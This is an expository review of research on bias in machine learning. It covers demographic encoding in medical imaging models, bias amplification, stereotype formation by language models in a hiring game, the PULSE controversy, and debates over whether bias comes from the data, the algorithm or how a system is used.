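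Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied erasure to 24 patient characteristics, including 20 illnesses, using 230,697 chest X-rays. They kept six image models fixed, four trained on everyday pictures and two on medical images. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of each model's representation that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic, retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings, and recorded how far the AUC fell.

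The characteristics that the models encoded best often contributed little to their performance. A probe could detect sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered performance by less than 0.001. For Black or white race, the probe scored 0.83 and removal lowered performance by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to detect, at 0.774, yet removing it lowered performance by 0.018, the most of any characteristic. Removing age lowered performance by 0.012.

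The drop in performance was larger when a characteristic was more closely associated with the finding in the patients themselves. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio. If 40 of 100 patients with heart failure have fluid around the lungs, and 10 of 100 other patients do, the odds are 40/60 and 10/90, and the ratio is 6. The size of this ratio, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about half of the variation in the drop. Where the researchers could also include how strongly the characteristic was encoded, this explained less than one percentage point more of the variation. Sex is only weakly associated with fluid around the lungs, so a classifier gains little from using it, even if it is easy to detect in the image.

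Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so they measured how much a characteristic adds to accuracy, which can differ from how much a given classifier uses it. If the shadow alone is enough to identify who has fluid, removing h₂ from the tilted network and retraining would restore the original weights, and accuracy would go up. Training seldom produces a tilt that doesn't help on the training data, so a drop of 0.0015 still suggests that the classifiers used race very little. But that figure is an average over all patients, and a few people close to the threshold could be affected much more.

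In the same study, Kim and colleagues measured the difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups. Averaged across findings, it was 0.071 before race was removed and 0.070 after. They conclude that the gap doesn't come from a removable link between race and diagnosis. But removing race could hardly have changed the gap, because it subtracts the same list of numbers from every Black patient's representation. Unless retraining alters the weights, a linear classifier still ranks Black patients in the same order, and a group's AUC depends only on that order. In the tilted network, for example, every score in group B is 0.5 too low, which makes the network miss many more patients but leaves the AUC within the group unchanged.

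Error rates at a fixed threshold would reveal such a shift, and in this study they differed more between groups than AUC did. False alarm rates differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between age groups and between racial groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used such error rates, and they trained whole networks for each disease instead of adding a classifier to a fixed model, so their finding that encoding is associated with unfairness is compatible with the small effects Kim and colleagues measured.

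### Shortcut or shared biology?

Suppose erasing age makes a model worse at detecting glaucoma, an optic nerve disease that becomes much more common with age. The model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, which Sharma calls a *shortcut*. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, so that erasing signs of one also erases signs of the other, which Sharma calls an *overlap*.

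A hypothetical measurement of the optic nerve rises by one point for each decade of life. If glaucoma adds two points, the measurement helps identify people with the disease even when everyone in the sample is 70. Without that increase, the measurement helps only when the people in the sample who have glaucoma are older than those who don't.

Sharma's test follows from this. It pairs each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by no more than two years, retrains the classifier on the pairs, and erases age and sex again. A shortcut should now cost nothing to erase, while an overlap should still cost something. Removing any two directions does a little damage, so Sharma also shuffled ages and sexes among the patients and erased those:

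excess cost = cost of erasing real age and sex − average cost of erasing shuffled age and sex

Sharma averaged the excess over 20 pairings. The test covered three models on each of two sets of retinal photographs, PAPILA and ODIR-5K, and three models on each of two conditions in chest X-rays.

| Condition | Cost in all patients (AUC) | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
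| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | none | not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | none to 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.013 to 0.022 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Erasure alone suggested reliance on demographics in all twelve cases but did not show the reason for it. Matching pairs by age removed the drop in performance in most cases. For enlarged hearts, a small drop remained until the pairs were also matched by sex. A researcher who matched only by age would have taken that drop for shared biology. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain every drop.

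The strength of that conclusion depends on whether the test could detect an overlap. To check, Sharma created one by shifting the representations of diseased eyes half a standard deviation towards old age. The loss in all patients was 0.125, but the excess was only 0.007, because the classifier recovered much of the lost signal from other directions. A planted shortcut produced false excesses of up to 0.005 in one model. The test can therefore miss a moderate overlap in retinal photographs. It was more sensitive on chest X-rays, where the same shift gave an excess of 0.024.

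Again, how well a model encoded a group was a poor predictor of how much it used that information. On PAPILA, DINOv2 encoded age much less well than RETFound, but its performance fell more when Sharma erased the age information.

The closest example of a prejudiced category in these studies also comes from PAPILA. Its healthy volunteers were younger than its glaucoma patients, so it gives a model too few examples of healthy old eyes. When Sharma adjusted part of RETFound to this dataset, accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlation between age and glaucoma score among people with healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Even before the adjustment, the ten healthy eyes with the highest scores belonged to people 15 years older, on average, than the ten with the lowest, although an estimated measure of optic nerve damage was similar in both groups. Some link with age would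 be reasonable because older people get glaucoma more often. But the part that comes from the shortage of healthy old people in the sample rests on an unrepresentative picture of them, as the working notion of a prejudiced category requires.

### Cropping the picture

Other researchers try to keep group information from reaching the model. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks on X-rays from Boston after altering the images in one of three ways. They blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them (masking), cut the image down to a rectangle containing the lungs (cropping), or evened out the local contrast. On new images from the same hospital, race was about equally easy to read in every case, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.64. On images from Stanford, the results differed by method.

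| Alteration | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Gap between races in AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowered the encoding of race with hardly any loss in diagnosis. They describe this as reducing racial shortcut learning, but they measured encoding and did not test whether the classifiers used race. The last column of the table also gives little support to the idea that less encoding means more equal treatment. Masking reduced the encoding of race the most but did not change the gap. Evening out the contrast narrowed the gap about as much as cropping did, without reducing the encoding. On the Boston images, the gap was slightly larger with cropping than without.

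### When use is not prejudice

It can also be good for a model to use a group. Suppose healthy hearts average 13 cm across in men and 11.5 cm in women, and a certain disease adds 2 cm. A program that ignores sex and flags every heart wider than 14 cm will catch a typical man with the disease, whose heart measures 15 cm, but miss a typical woman with it, whose heart measures 13.5 cm. A program that uses sex to set a separate threshold of 12.5 cm for women will catch both. Removing information about sex would therefore harm women, even if it was meant to protect them.

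Yang, Zhang and colleagues give breast cancer as a case in which sex is a direct cause of risk. There, they suggest, a model should rely on sex to the extent that sex really affects the disease. They regard race as different, since its influence on the conditions they studied may be indirect, for example through poverty, and may vary from place to place. (Whether a category can be prejudiced when it relies on accurate information about a group is a further question.)

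To show that a diagnostic program is prejudiced against Black patients, researchers would have to change the race information in the program without retraining it, and count how many diagnoses change at the threshold the hospital uses. They would also need an independent check on who is ill. The labels in the large X-ray collections come mostly from radiologists' reports, and if radiologists missed a disease more often in one group, the labels would hide the same error in the program. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling the patients cannot correct this.

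Suppose CT scans confirm similar amounts of fluid in 100 Black and 100 white patients, and the program finds it in 72 of the Black patients and 78 of the white patients. If removing the race information brings both figures to 76, the program was using race, and the amount of fluid cannot justify the difference. The researchers could then retrain the program on a representative set of patients with checked labels. If it now finds fluid equally often in both groups, the old category was based on inaccurate information about Black patients and was prejudiced.

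If removing race leaves the figures at 72 and 78, the program may still be prejudiced. Its training data may have included too few examples of how the disease looks in Black patients. The school program that assessed pupils' attention went wrong in the same way, even though it had no record of their family background.

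## Does the prejudice come only from the data?

Retraining a program on representative patients will remove its prejudice only if the original training data caused it. Many engineers hold that classifiers in general are prejudiced because their training data are, a view often linked with the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If they are right, changing the data should change the prejudice, and changing anything else while the data stay fixed should make little difference.

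The evidence fits the first prediction well and the second much less well. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), which supports the first, studied the tendency to favour one's own group and disparage others. It found that language models given further training on tweets by American partisans took on the biases in the tweets.

### How training strengthens a pattern

Suppose a program has to label the person in a picture as a man or a woman. Its training data include 300 pictures of people cooking, 200 of women and 100 of men. Half of the pictures show the person clearly. The other half show only a pair of hands and a pan, with the same mix of women and men.

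The program gets the 150 clear pictures right. For the other 150, its only information is that two cooks in three are women. If it outputs "woman" every time, it will be right about 100 times. If it outputs "woman" for a random two thirds of them, to match the data, it will be right only about 83 times (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9). A program trained for accuracy will therefore output "woman" for every unclear picture. Over the whole set it outputs "woman" 250 times out of 300, or 83%, although only 67% of the cooks are women.

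Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's output links a group to a trait more strongly than its training data does. In this example, the two thirds came from the data, and the rest came from requiring the program to choose one label for each picture. If it had reported "woman, 67%" for each unclear picture, its probabilities would have added up to the right number of women.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found nearly the same figures in a real model. They used imSitu, a dataset of pictures labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training pictures and 84% in the model's output for new ones. (The paper describes this as a rise from 33% to 68%, which is the gap between women's share and men's.)

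Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average was 7 points for activities in which one sex already made up more than 70% of the people.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the model's outputs as a batch to keep the ratio of men to women in each activity close to that in the training data. This cut the amplification by about 40%, with almost no loss of accuracy. They did not change the training pictures or the trained weights, so the data cannot be the whole cause. However, the adjustment aims only to match the training data, so a model that met this aim perfectly would still predict two women for every man in pictures of cooking.

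### Equal numbers of men and women

An obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of pictures of men and women cooking. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried this with imSitu and COCO, a dataset of pictures labelled with everyday objects. They discarded pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women, then trained a network to predict the labels. They trained a second network to predict the person's gender from the first network's outputs alone.

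On the balanced COCO pictures, the second network guessed correctly 63.2% of the time from the model's predictions and 52.9% of the time from the correct labels. The researchers had added random errors to those labels so that they were no more accurate than the model. They measured amplification as the difference between the two rates, which was 10.4 points with balancing and 9.9 without. For imSitu, it was 21.6 points with balancing and 20.5 without.

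Wang and colleagues blame unlabelled content in the pictures. Suppose children often appear in pictures of cooking, and appear more often with women than with men across the dataset. A network may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking and then apply the label "cooking" to too many women. The prejudice could therefore still come from the data, since the content of the pictures is unbalanced even though the labels are balanced.

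The measure may also exaggerate the problem. The second network received the model's raw scores, but it received the correct labels only as yes or no. A raw score shows how strongly the model predicts "knife" or "handbag", and this extra detail could reveal a person's gender even if it never changed which objects the model reported. Some of the 10 points may therefore come from gender information that the model encodes but does not use.

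Changing the training method is more informative, because the data stay the same. Wang and colleagues used the two-network training method that others later used on chest X-rays to reduce the gender information in the representation. On the same balanced pictures, amplification fell from 10.4 points to 2.5 for COCO and from 21.6 to 4.6 for imSitu, though accuracy also fell somewhat.

### Groups that differ in nothing else

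To rule out hidden differences such as the children, researchers need groups that are alike in everything except membership. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) made such groups by inverting some pictures of clothing and everyday objects, as in a photographic negative. They divided the kinds of object at random into two classes, A and B, and inverted more pictures in one class than in the other, for instance 70% of A and 30% of B. Inversion has nothing to do with whether a picture shows a coat, so any link between the two came from the researchers.

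The networks amplified nothing when inversion was equally common in both classes, but they consistently exaggerated the link between inversion and a class when it was moderately more common there. If 70% of the inverted pictures belonged to class A, for example, a network would assign more than 70% of them to A. Amplification therefore needed an existing imbalance, which fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that their balanced pictures contained hidden imbalances.

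But the amount of amplification also depended on the network. Hall and colleagues varied its size while keeping the degree of imbalance fixed, and found that the smallest and largest networks amplified more than those in between. They suggest that a small network relies on whatever is easiest to detect, in this case inversion, while a large one can detect both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to make its predictions more confident. The strength of the penalty on large weights also affected amplification, and the setting that gave the least amplification did not give the highest accuracy.

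Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. This is true for many classifiers of people, since someone's apparent sex is usually easier to recognise in a photograph than their occupation.

These experiments used image networks that are now old. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) has since developed a mathematical theory of the effect and tested its predictions in experiments, which again showed amplification. More recent work on language models instead examines whether a model can acquire a bias that its sources do not endorse, or do not contain at all.

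### Copying a bias from a paper that criticises it

People often describe a bias to warn others against it. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 copy biases from such descriptions. It studied economic biases, not prejudice against social groups.

One of these was loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The models read the summary of one of three scientific reviews, which put the average weight of a loss at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times that of a gain, and then accepted or refused bets on a coin toss. Someone who weighs losses at 1.96 will refuse a bet that wins $6 on heads and loses $5 on tails, because the loss counts as $9.80, but someone who weighs them at 1.07 will accept it, because the loss counts as only $5.35. The more loss aversion a review reported, the more the models showed, even though the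 text presented it as a bias.

In another experiment, the models were given text saying that two currencies had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference is no evidence that people like Tenits better, because 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas. The models still tended to favour Tenits in their own choices.

If models copy social prejudice in the same way, a careful paper on sexism in schools could make a model more sexist, and the fault would lie in how the model uses accurate text. The experiments give only limited support for this. The researchers put the reviews in the prompt rather than the training data, and told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that copied the bias may have been following that instruction. Models may also be less likely to copy a social prejudice than loss aversion, because they are trained against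 social stereotypes and have no comparable training against loss aversion.

### Stereotypes about invented groups

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, found that people can form stereotypes even when the groups do not differ and nobody has told them otherwise. Volunteers explored a fictional city with four groups of inhabitants, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, they chose a member of one group to help with a small business, and earned a cent if that person helped. Members of every group helped 90% of the time, but the volunteers did not know this.

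A player who picks a Tufa first and gets help has little reason to try anyone else, so she mostly sticks with Tufas. By round 28 she might have met 25 Tufas, 23 of whom helped, and three Wekis, two of whom helped. The groups now look quite different to her, at 92% and 67%. If the Tufas had only been lucky at the start, she would have found out by continuing to meet them. But she has stopped choosing Wekis, so she won't find out that they were unlucky, and her sample of them will stay unrepresentative.

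In the larger of two experiments, with 2,005 people, volunteers who chose groups for themselves estimated that their most-chosen group would help 84 times in 100 and their least-chosen group 52 times. Others met ten people from each group at random, and their estimates ranged from 90 to 68. Ranking each person's groups before averaging produces some spread by itself, so the difference between the two ranges matters more than the size of either. A third set of volunteers made no choices but saw the choices and results of someone who had. Their estimates ranged from 89 to 54, so the skewed sample was enough to produce the stereotype even in people who hadn't chosen it.

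Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models play a later version of this game. The model plays a consultant who fills vacancies in the city. There are four kinds of job, which people see as requiring both warmth and competence (doctors), competence alone (lawyers), warmth alone (childcare aides) or neither (janitors). In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each group applies for a job. The model picks one and immediately finds out whether the hire succeeded. As before, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in any job.

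To measure how far each group ended up in its own kind of job, the researchers used entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If p is the share of a group's hires that went to each kind of job, then

score = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ p log₂ p)

The score is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four kinds of job, and 2 if each group does only one kind. People averaged 0.84, which is the score when each group has seven of its ten hires in one kind of job, two in another and one in a third. The leading models averaged 1.39, which is the score when each group is split 85% to 15% between two kinds.

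| Who did the hiring | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

(Random choice scores above zero because ten hires seldom divide evenly.)

If the models had learned associations with the name "Aima" from their training text, Aimas should have ended up in the same jobs in every run. Mostly they didn't, and the assignments varied about as much from run to run as from person to person.

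Wu and colleagues also asked the models to fill single vacancies with no earlier results to learn from, and pooled 400 choices for each model. The researchers concluded that the models had no prior associations because all the scores were below 0.25. But 0.25 is the score for 40 random hires, while 400 would score about 0.02 because chance differences mostly average out. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 and Qwen 0.19 when they answered directly, so these two may have had some preferences from the start. When the models reasoned first, they scored only 0.03 to 0.08, yet they still sorted the groups heavily in the full game.

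### Larger models and possible remedies

In every model family Wu and colleagues tested, newer and larger models sorted the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's score was over eight times that of the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on a standard test of stereotypes tended to do worse on this one. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, the newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

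A low score does not guarantee fairness, however. A model that gave all 40 jobs to Tufas would score 0, because the score measures which kinds of job a group gets, not how many. Some of the older models could have scored low because they favored one group in this way.

Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which the groups really differed. Each group succeeded 90% of the time at one kind of job and 75% to 85% of the time at the others. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, and doubling the number of rounds did not help. The researchers blame poor exploration, but the task may have been close to impossible. Forty hires spread over 16 combinations of group and job leave two or three for each, too few to tell a 90% success rate from an 85% one.

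The researchers tried several ways of reducing the sorting. Reasoning step by step helped a little, and making the models' outputs more random hardly helped. Lowering everyone's chance of success to 10% helped more, because frequent failures led the models to try other groups. In a similar game about resettling refugees, telling the models each person's age and education lowered the average score by 0.70. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42.

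Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. Making diversity part of the goal they had to maximise worked best, and almost every model except Gemini then scored below random choice. However, if one group really is better at some job, this remedy leads the model to make fewer successful hires.

Wu and colleagues repeated the game with real groups, using White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and jobs that American stereotypes link to each. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still sorted the groups heavily, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52, but now the same groups tended to get the same jobs in every run. Most of these assignments seem to have come from stereotypes in the training data, before the models saw any results.

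### Was the haste itself learned?

In the experiment with invented groups, every group in the city had the same chance of success, and a program that hired at random would have collected a fair sample. One reply from someone who blames the data is that the results of the 40 hires are data too, and that the model followed them. That is true, and the volunteers who watched another player's choices show how much influence a skewed sample can have. But the sample in this experiment became skewed because of how the model chose.

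The other reply is that the models learned to explore too little. Their training text is full of people who judge a group by one or two of its members. Tech Brew quotes one of the researchers as saying that the models are largely optimised to generalise from limited data. If so, the prejudice still comes from training data, but less directly.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths ran a simulation relevant to this reply, in which a simple program played their game with no training data. The program counts successes and failures for each group, starting at one of each, so its first estimate of every group's success rate is 1/2. One success with a Tufa raises the estimate for Tufas to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4, while the other groups stay at 1/2. In each round, the program draws a plausible success rate for each group at random, from a range that narrows as the counts grow, and picks the group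 with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, is a standard way to earn as much as possible over many rounds.

In 50 simulated games, the program typically settled on one group and underestimated how often the others helped. Its estimates were more accurate when it picked groups at random. Its starting estimate, that strangers help half the time, was too low for a city where 90% do, so a group that helped early seemed unusually helpful. But the programmers supplied that estimate, and it was the same for all four groups.

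The simulation shows that a system can explore too little without having learned to do so from data. It does not show that this happens in language models, which may also have learned the habit. The habit is not fixed, since changing the goal with a diversity bonus largely removed the sorting without retraining. A direct test would train one copy of a model on problems that reward quick generalisation and another on problems that reward trying untested options, then have both play the hiring game. If the second copy sorted the groups much less, the reply would be right about where the habit came from.

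Even then, the training data would contain a general habit but no prejudice against Aimas, so an engineer who tried to remove stereotypes about them from the data would find none.

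## Does the prejudice belong to the data, the model or its use?

In June 2020, people on Twitter tried PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. When somebody gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. According to VentureBeat, it also gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and turned Muhammad Ali white. Synced (2020) reports that the academic Brad Wyble said the Obama picture showed the dangers of bias in AI, and that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied to him.

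LeCun claimed that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said PULSE made everyone look white because its network had learned from a collection of photographs that mostly showed white people, and that the same system would make everyone look African if it learned from pictures taken in Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

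According to The Gradient, LeCun then denied having said that systems are biased *only* when data is. He listed five causes of social bias, which were the data, the features, the model's architecture, the training objective, and how people deploy the system. But he argued that data had become the main cause, because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs and choosing one type of network over another does not in itself favour any type of person.

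LeCun and Gebru agreed that bias has several causes but disagreed about which matters most. Neither made clear whether the bias lies in the photographs, the procedure that learned from them, the trained model or what people do with it.

### Why Obama came out white

PULSE cannot recover the original face, because the blurred picture no longer contains it. Instead, it searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate for one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size (Menon, Damian and colleagues, *PULSE*, 2020). At the most extreme setting, the input is 16 pixels square and the output 1,024 pixels square, so a great many faces fit. PULSE is not a classifier, but like a classifier it gives one answer where the evidence allows several.

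After the complaints, the researchers looked for the cause. Widening or narrowing the range of faces that PULSE searched made no difference, and neither did starting the search from many random points. PULSE found a match for 79% of Black faces and 83% of white ones, but for 87% to 90% of the faces in five other groups, so failed searches could not explain why it favoured white faces. Menon and colleagues mainly blamed StyleGAN, citing a finding that 72.6% of the faces it generates are white and 10.1% Black. This fits LeCun's explanation, but the researchers add that generators of this kind can leave out some of the variety in their training data, which may make an imbalance worse.

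The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, he used the same StyleGAN with a different search method and got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture of Obama. He said he had only started from different random points, which Menon and colleagues had found made no difference. Klingemann's result comes from one photograph, so Menon and colleagues have the better evidence, but it doesn't settle how much the search method matters.

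The search method could matter in the same way as choosing one label for each unclear picture of a cook. Suppose 73 of 100 matching faces are white. A program that picks one of the 100 at random will show a white face 73% of the time, while a program that returns the most common type will always show a white face, even though both use the same generator and training photographs.

Another critic, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, pointed out that changing the formula that measures error during training changes the faces a program produces, even when the data stay the same. Suppose a program has to guess the brightness of a blurred patch of skin, and among the training faces that match, 70 have a brightness of 80 and 30 have a brightness of 40. To minimise the squared error, it should guess the average, 68. To minimise the absolute error, it should guess the median, 80. El Mhamdi predicted that the median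 would make more people look Black, but in this example it produces lighter skin than the average does.

The line between data and algorithm is also less clear than people in the dispute assumed. LeCun's preferred remedy was to show the network each category equally often during training, and another researcher replied that this is an algorithmic choice too. Suppose a dataset has 900 white faces and 100 Black ones. An engineer can copy each Black face until it appears nine times, which changes the data, or multiply the error on each Black face by nine, which changes the algorithm. The total error that training is meant to reduce is the same in both cases.

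### Alphabetical order in Toronto

Stinson argues that algorithms themselves can be biased, using "algorithm" in a sense common in computer science, to mean a set of rules for a particular task. This sense falls between two others. If "algorithm" meant a piece of pure mathematics, the claim would be silly, since nobody thinks the logical operation "exclusive or" is elitist. If it meant a whole system at work in an institution, such as a police force's use of face recognition, the claim would be obviously true.

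Alphabetical order is a rule of this kind. It is harmless at a conference where it decides which desk people queue at. In the 2020–21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes, but they hadn't hired enough teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet got theirs last, so pupils whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks. The overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian. Surnames can act as a proxy for race because some are more common in one racial group than in another. In US census data, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

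Stinson also supervised an exam where alphabetical order had put about 80 students with Z surnames in one hall, all but one of them Asian. The hall had the same lighting and desks as the others, so nobody was disadvantaged. The rule was discriminatory in Toronto because a pupil's place in the alphabet decided when lessons began. Correcting the data would not have helped there, because it would have meant changing the children's surnames.

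The Toronto case is good evidence that a rule can discriminate in one use and not in another, but weaker evidence about prejudice, because alphabetical order does not depend on any belief about Chinese-Canadian pupils, accurate or otherwise. A fairer survey of these pupils would not have changed who waited. Under the working notion of prejudice, the school boards treated them unfairly without using a prejudiced category.

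### Complete data, poor results

Stinson's other cases are better evidence that the fault can lie in an algorithm or a model. In 2020, the UK cancelled its final school exams because of the pandemic, and an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had given to fit each school's past results. On average, grades fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods and rose at private schools. If nobody at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the model could not give any pupil there one. The records covered every school, and Stinson considers exam results arguably less biased than teachers' grades. The problem was how closely the model tied each pupil's grade to the school's past results.

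The model gave a school's past results too much weight in predicting its next pupil's grade. Suppose a school enters 25 pupils a year for an exam, and each has a 2% chance of an A*. The chance that none of its 75 pupils gets one over three years is 0.98⁷⁵, or about 22%. A model that then rules out an A* treats a small sample as a complete record of what the school's pupils can achieve. Under the working notion, the model's category of top pupils would be prejudiced against a social class if the schools it disadvantaged mostly served that class.

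Stinson also discusses k-means, a standard method for dividing data points into k clusters. It places k centres to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. A program might use it to place two clinics on a long road where fifty families live at kilometre 0, fifty at kilometre 10, and five at kilometre 30.

| Where the clinics go | Total squared distance | Farthest any family lives from a clinic |
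|---|---|---|
| Kilometres 0 and 11.8 | 1,818 | 18.2 km |
| Kilometres 5 and 30 | 2,500 | 5 km |

The method produces the first arrangement, which leaves the five families far from any clinic, even though the data contain every family at the right address. Ghadiri and colleagues, whom Stinson cites, changed the objective so that a small, distant group gets a centre of its own. If the program instead minimises the average squared distance for whichever group, large or small, is worse off, it produces the second arrangement.

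Someone who blames the data could correctly reply that the objective does no harm by itself, since the ordinary method would also choose the second arrangement if fifty families lived at kilometre 30. But the data are accurate, and the only way to balance them would be to move 45 more families to the end of the road. The five families do badly because of the combination of the objective and the population, and the program's designer can change only the objective.

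### Classifying the sources

Stinson recommends separating the location of a bias from responsibility for it. People can collect a skewed dataset without being careless, and well-meaning programmers can build a biased model. Stinson considers the researchers who built the criminality classifier negligent, because they could easily have found out what was wrong with the idea, but regards the Toronto school boards as a harder case.

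Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) sorts biases by origin. In Stinson's summary, *preexisting bias* exists independently of the system, and usually before it, in society or in the people who design it. *Technical bias* comes from the tools or the design, as when a small screen hides some options or a programmer turns a vague concept into a crude formula. *Emergent bias* appears once people use the system, for instance when it gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

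Stinson finds these categories too coarse. The phone app Street Bump detected bumps during car journeys and reported them so that a city could decide which roads to repair. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they sent more reports. This could be preexisting bias, since the inequality existed before the app, or technical bias, since the app needed a certain kind of phone, or emergent bias, since its users differed from those its designers expected.

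*Algorithmic Bias: Senses, Sources, Solutions* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) goes through the stages of building a system, using the example of a university that wants to predict which students will succeed.

- In *specifying the problem*, it has to decide what success is. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, first-year grades will make them look less promising than second-year grades would.
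- The *data* may accurately record a racist university, in which minority students really did worse. They may also be incomplete, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done.
- In *modelling and validation*, somebody has to decide which errors matter most, such as missing students who need help or offering help to those who don't.
- In *deployment*, a model built at a small private American university may fail at a large public one in China.

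The university's purpose can also reverse a model's effect. Minority students may lose places if the university rejects applicants with low predicted grades, but they may benefit if it uses the same predictions to offer tutoring. Like Kelly, Fazelpour and Danks define bias as systematic deviation from a norm, so they conclude that identical code can be biased at one university and unbiased at another.

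### Biased by design

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) attributes the prejudice to the kind of model. A language model is trained to give human text the highest possible probability, so the better it does this, the more closely it reproduces the patterns in what people write. Some of those patterns come from grammar or facts, and others from prejudice.

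Resnik gives three statements about nurses that are statistically true in America. The first, that a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is part of what the word means. The second, that a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, happens to be true, and there is nothing wrong with relying on it. The third, that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, also happens to be true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Resnik argues that a model trained only on which words occur together has no basis for telling them apart.

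A small calculation shows what training rewards. Suppose the next word after a passage about a nurse is "she" nine times in ten and "he" once. If a model gives "she" the probability p, its average loss is

−0.9 log₂ p − 0.1 log₂(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.47, when p is 0.9. A model that treats both options as equally likely, with p at 0.5, has a loss of 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards the imbalance in the text, whether that imbalance reflects a definition, a harmless fact or a stereotype.

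Companies then train their models further on people's ratings of the models' answers. Resnik doubts that this can solve the problem. The raters have biases of their own, norms change, and the training penalises the model for moving too far from its original state, because otherwise it may produce gibberish that happens to score well. No one can see clearly what the ratings have changed inside the model, either. Resnik compares such repairs to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else, and cites the covert prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found against speakers of African American English.

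This is a good argument that predicting text does not reward fairness, but a less convincing one that models cannot learn the difference between the three statements. People write about how insulting it is to mistake a woman doctor for a nurse, and they write no such complaints about blue uniforms, so the text contains evidence of the difference. Many models can identify a stereotype when prompted. Resnik replies that a model's explicit answers need not match its internal associations, but concedes that there is no proof that models lack the distinction.

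Resnik's position is also closer to LeCun's than the paper's title suggests. If people wrote nothing prejudiced, a model that imitated them perfectly would reproduce no prejudice. Resnik allows that carefully selected text might produce less bias, and limits the argument to general models trained on huge, unselected collections of text. For those models, the remedy would be a new design that separates what a word means from what tends to accompany it.

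### "Algorithms cannot be biased"

Some computer scientists think that the whole discussion rests on a mistake. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, for instance, wrote that learning algorithms can no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, combine this view with another that is common in AI research, that the human mind is an algorithm:

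1. People are algorithms.
2. Algorithms cannot be biased.
3. Therefore, people cannot be biased.

The conclusion is absurd, so something must be wrong with the premises. One could deny that people are algorithms, but many AI researchers would find that hard to accept. Bridewell and colleagues also examine the word "biased". A learning algorithm always has *inductive* bias, so in that sense the second premise is false. The premise is plausible only if "biased" means having absorbed a society's prejudices, and only for an algorithm that has not yet learned anything. But the people in the conclusion have been learning all their lives. The slogan shifts between these two senses of "biased", and from an untrained algorithm to a trained one.

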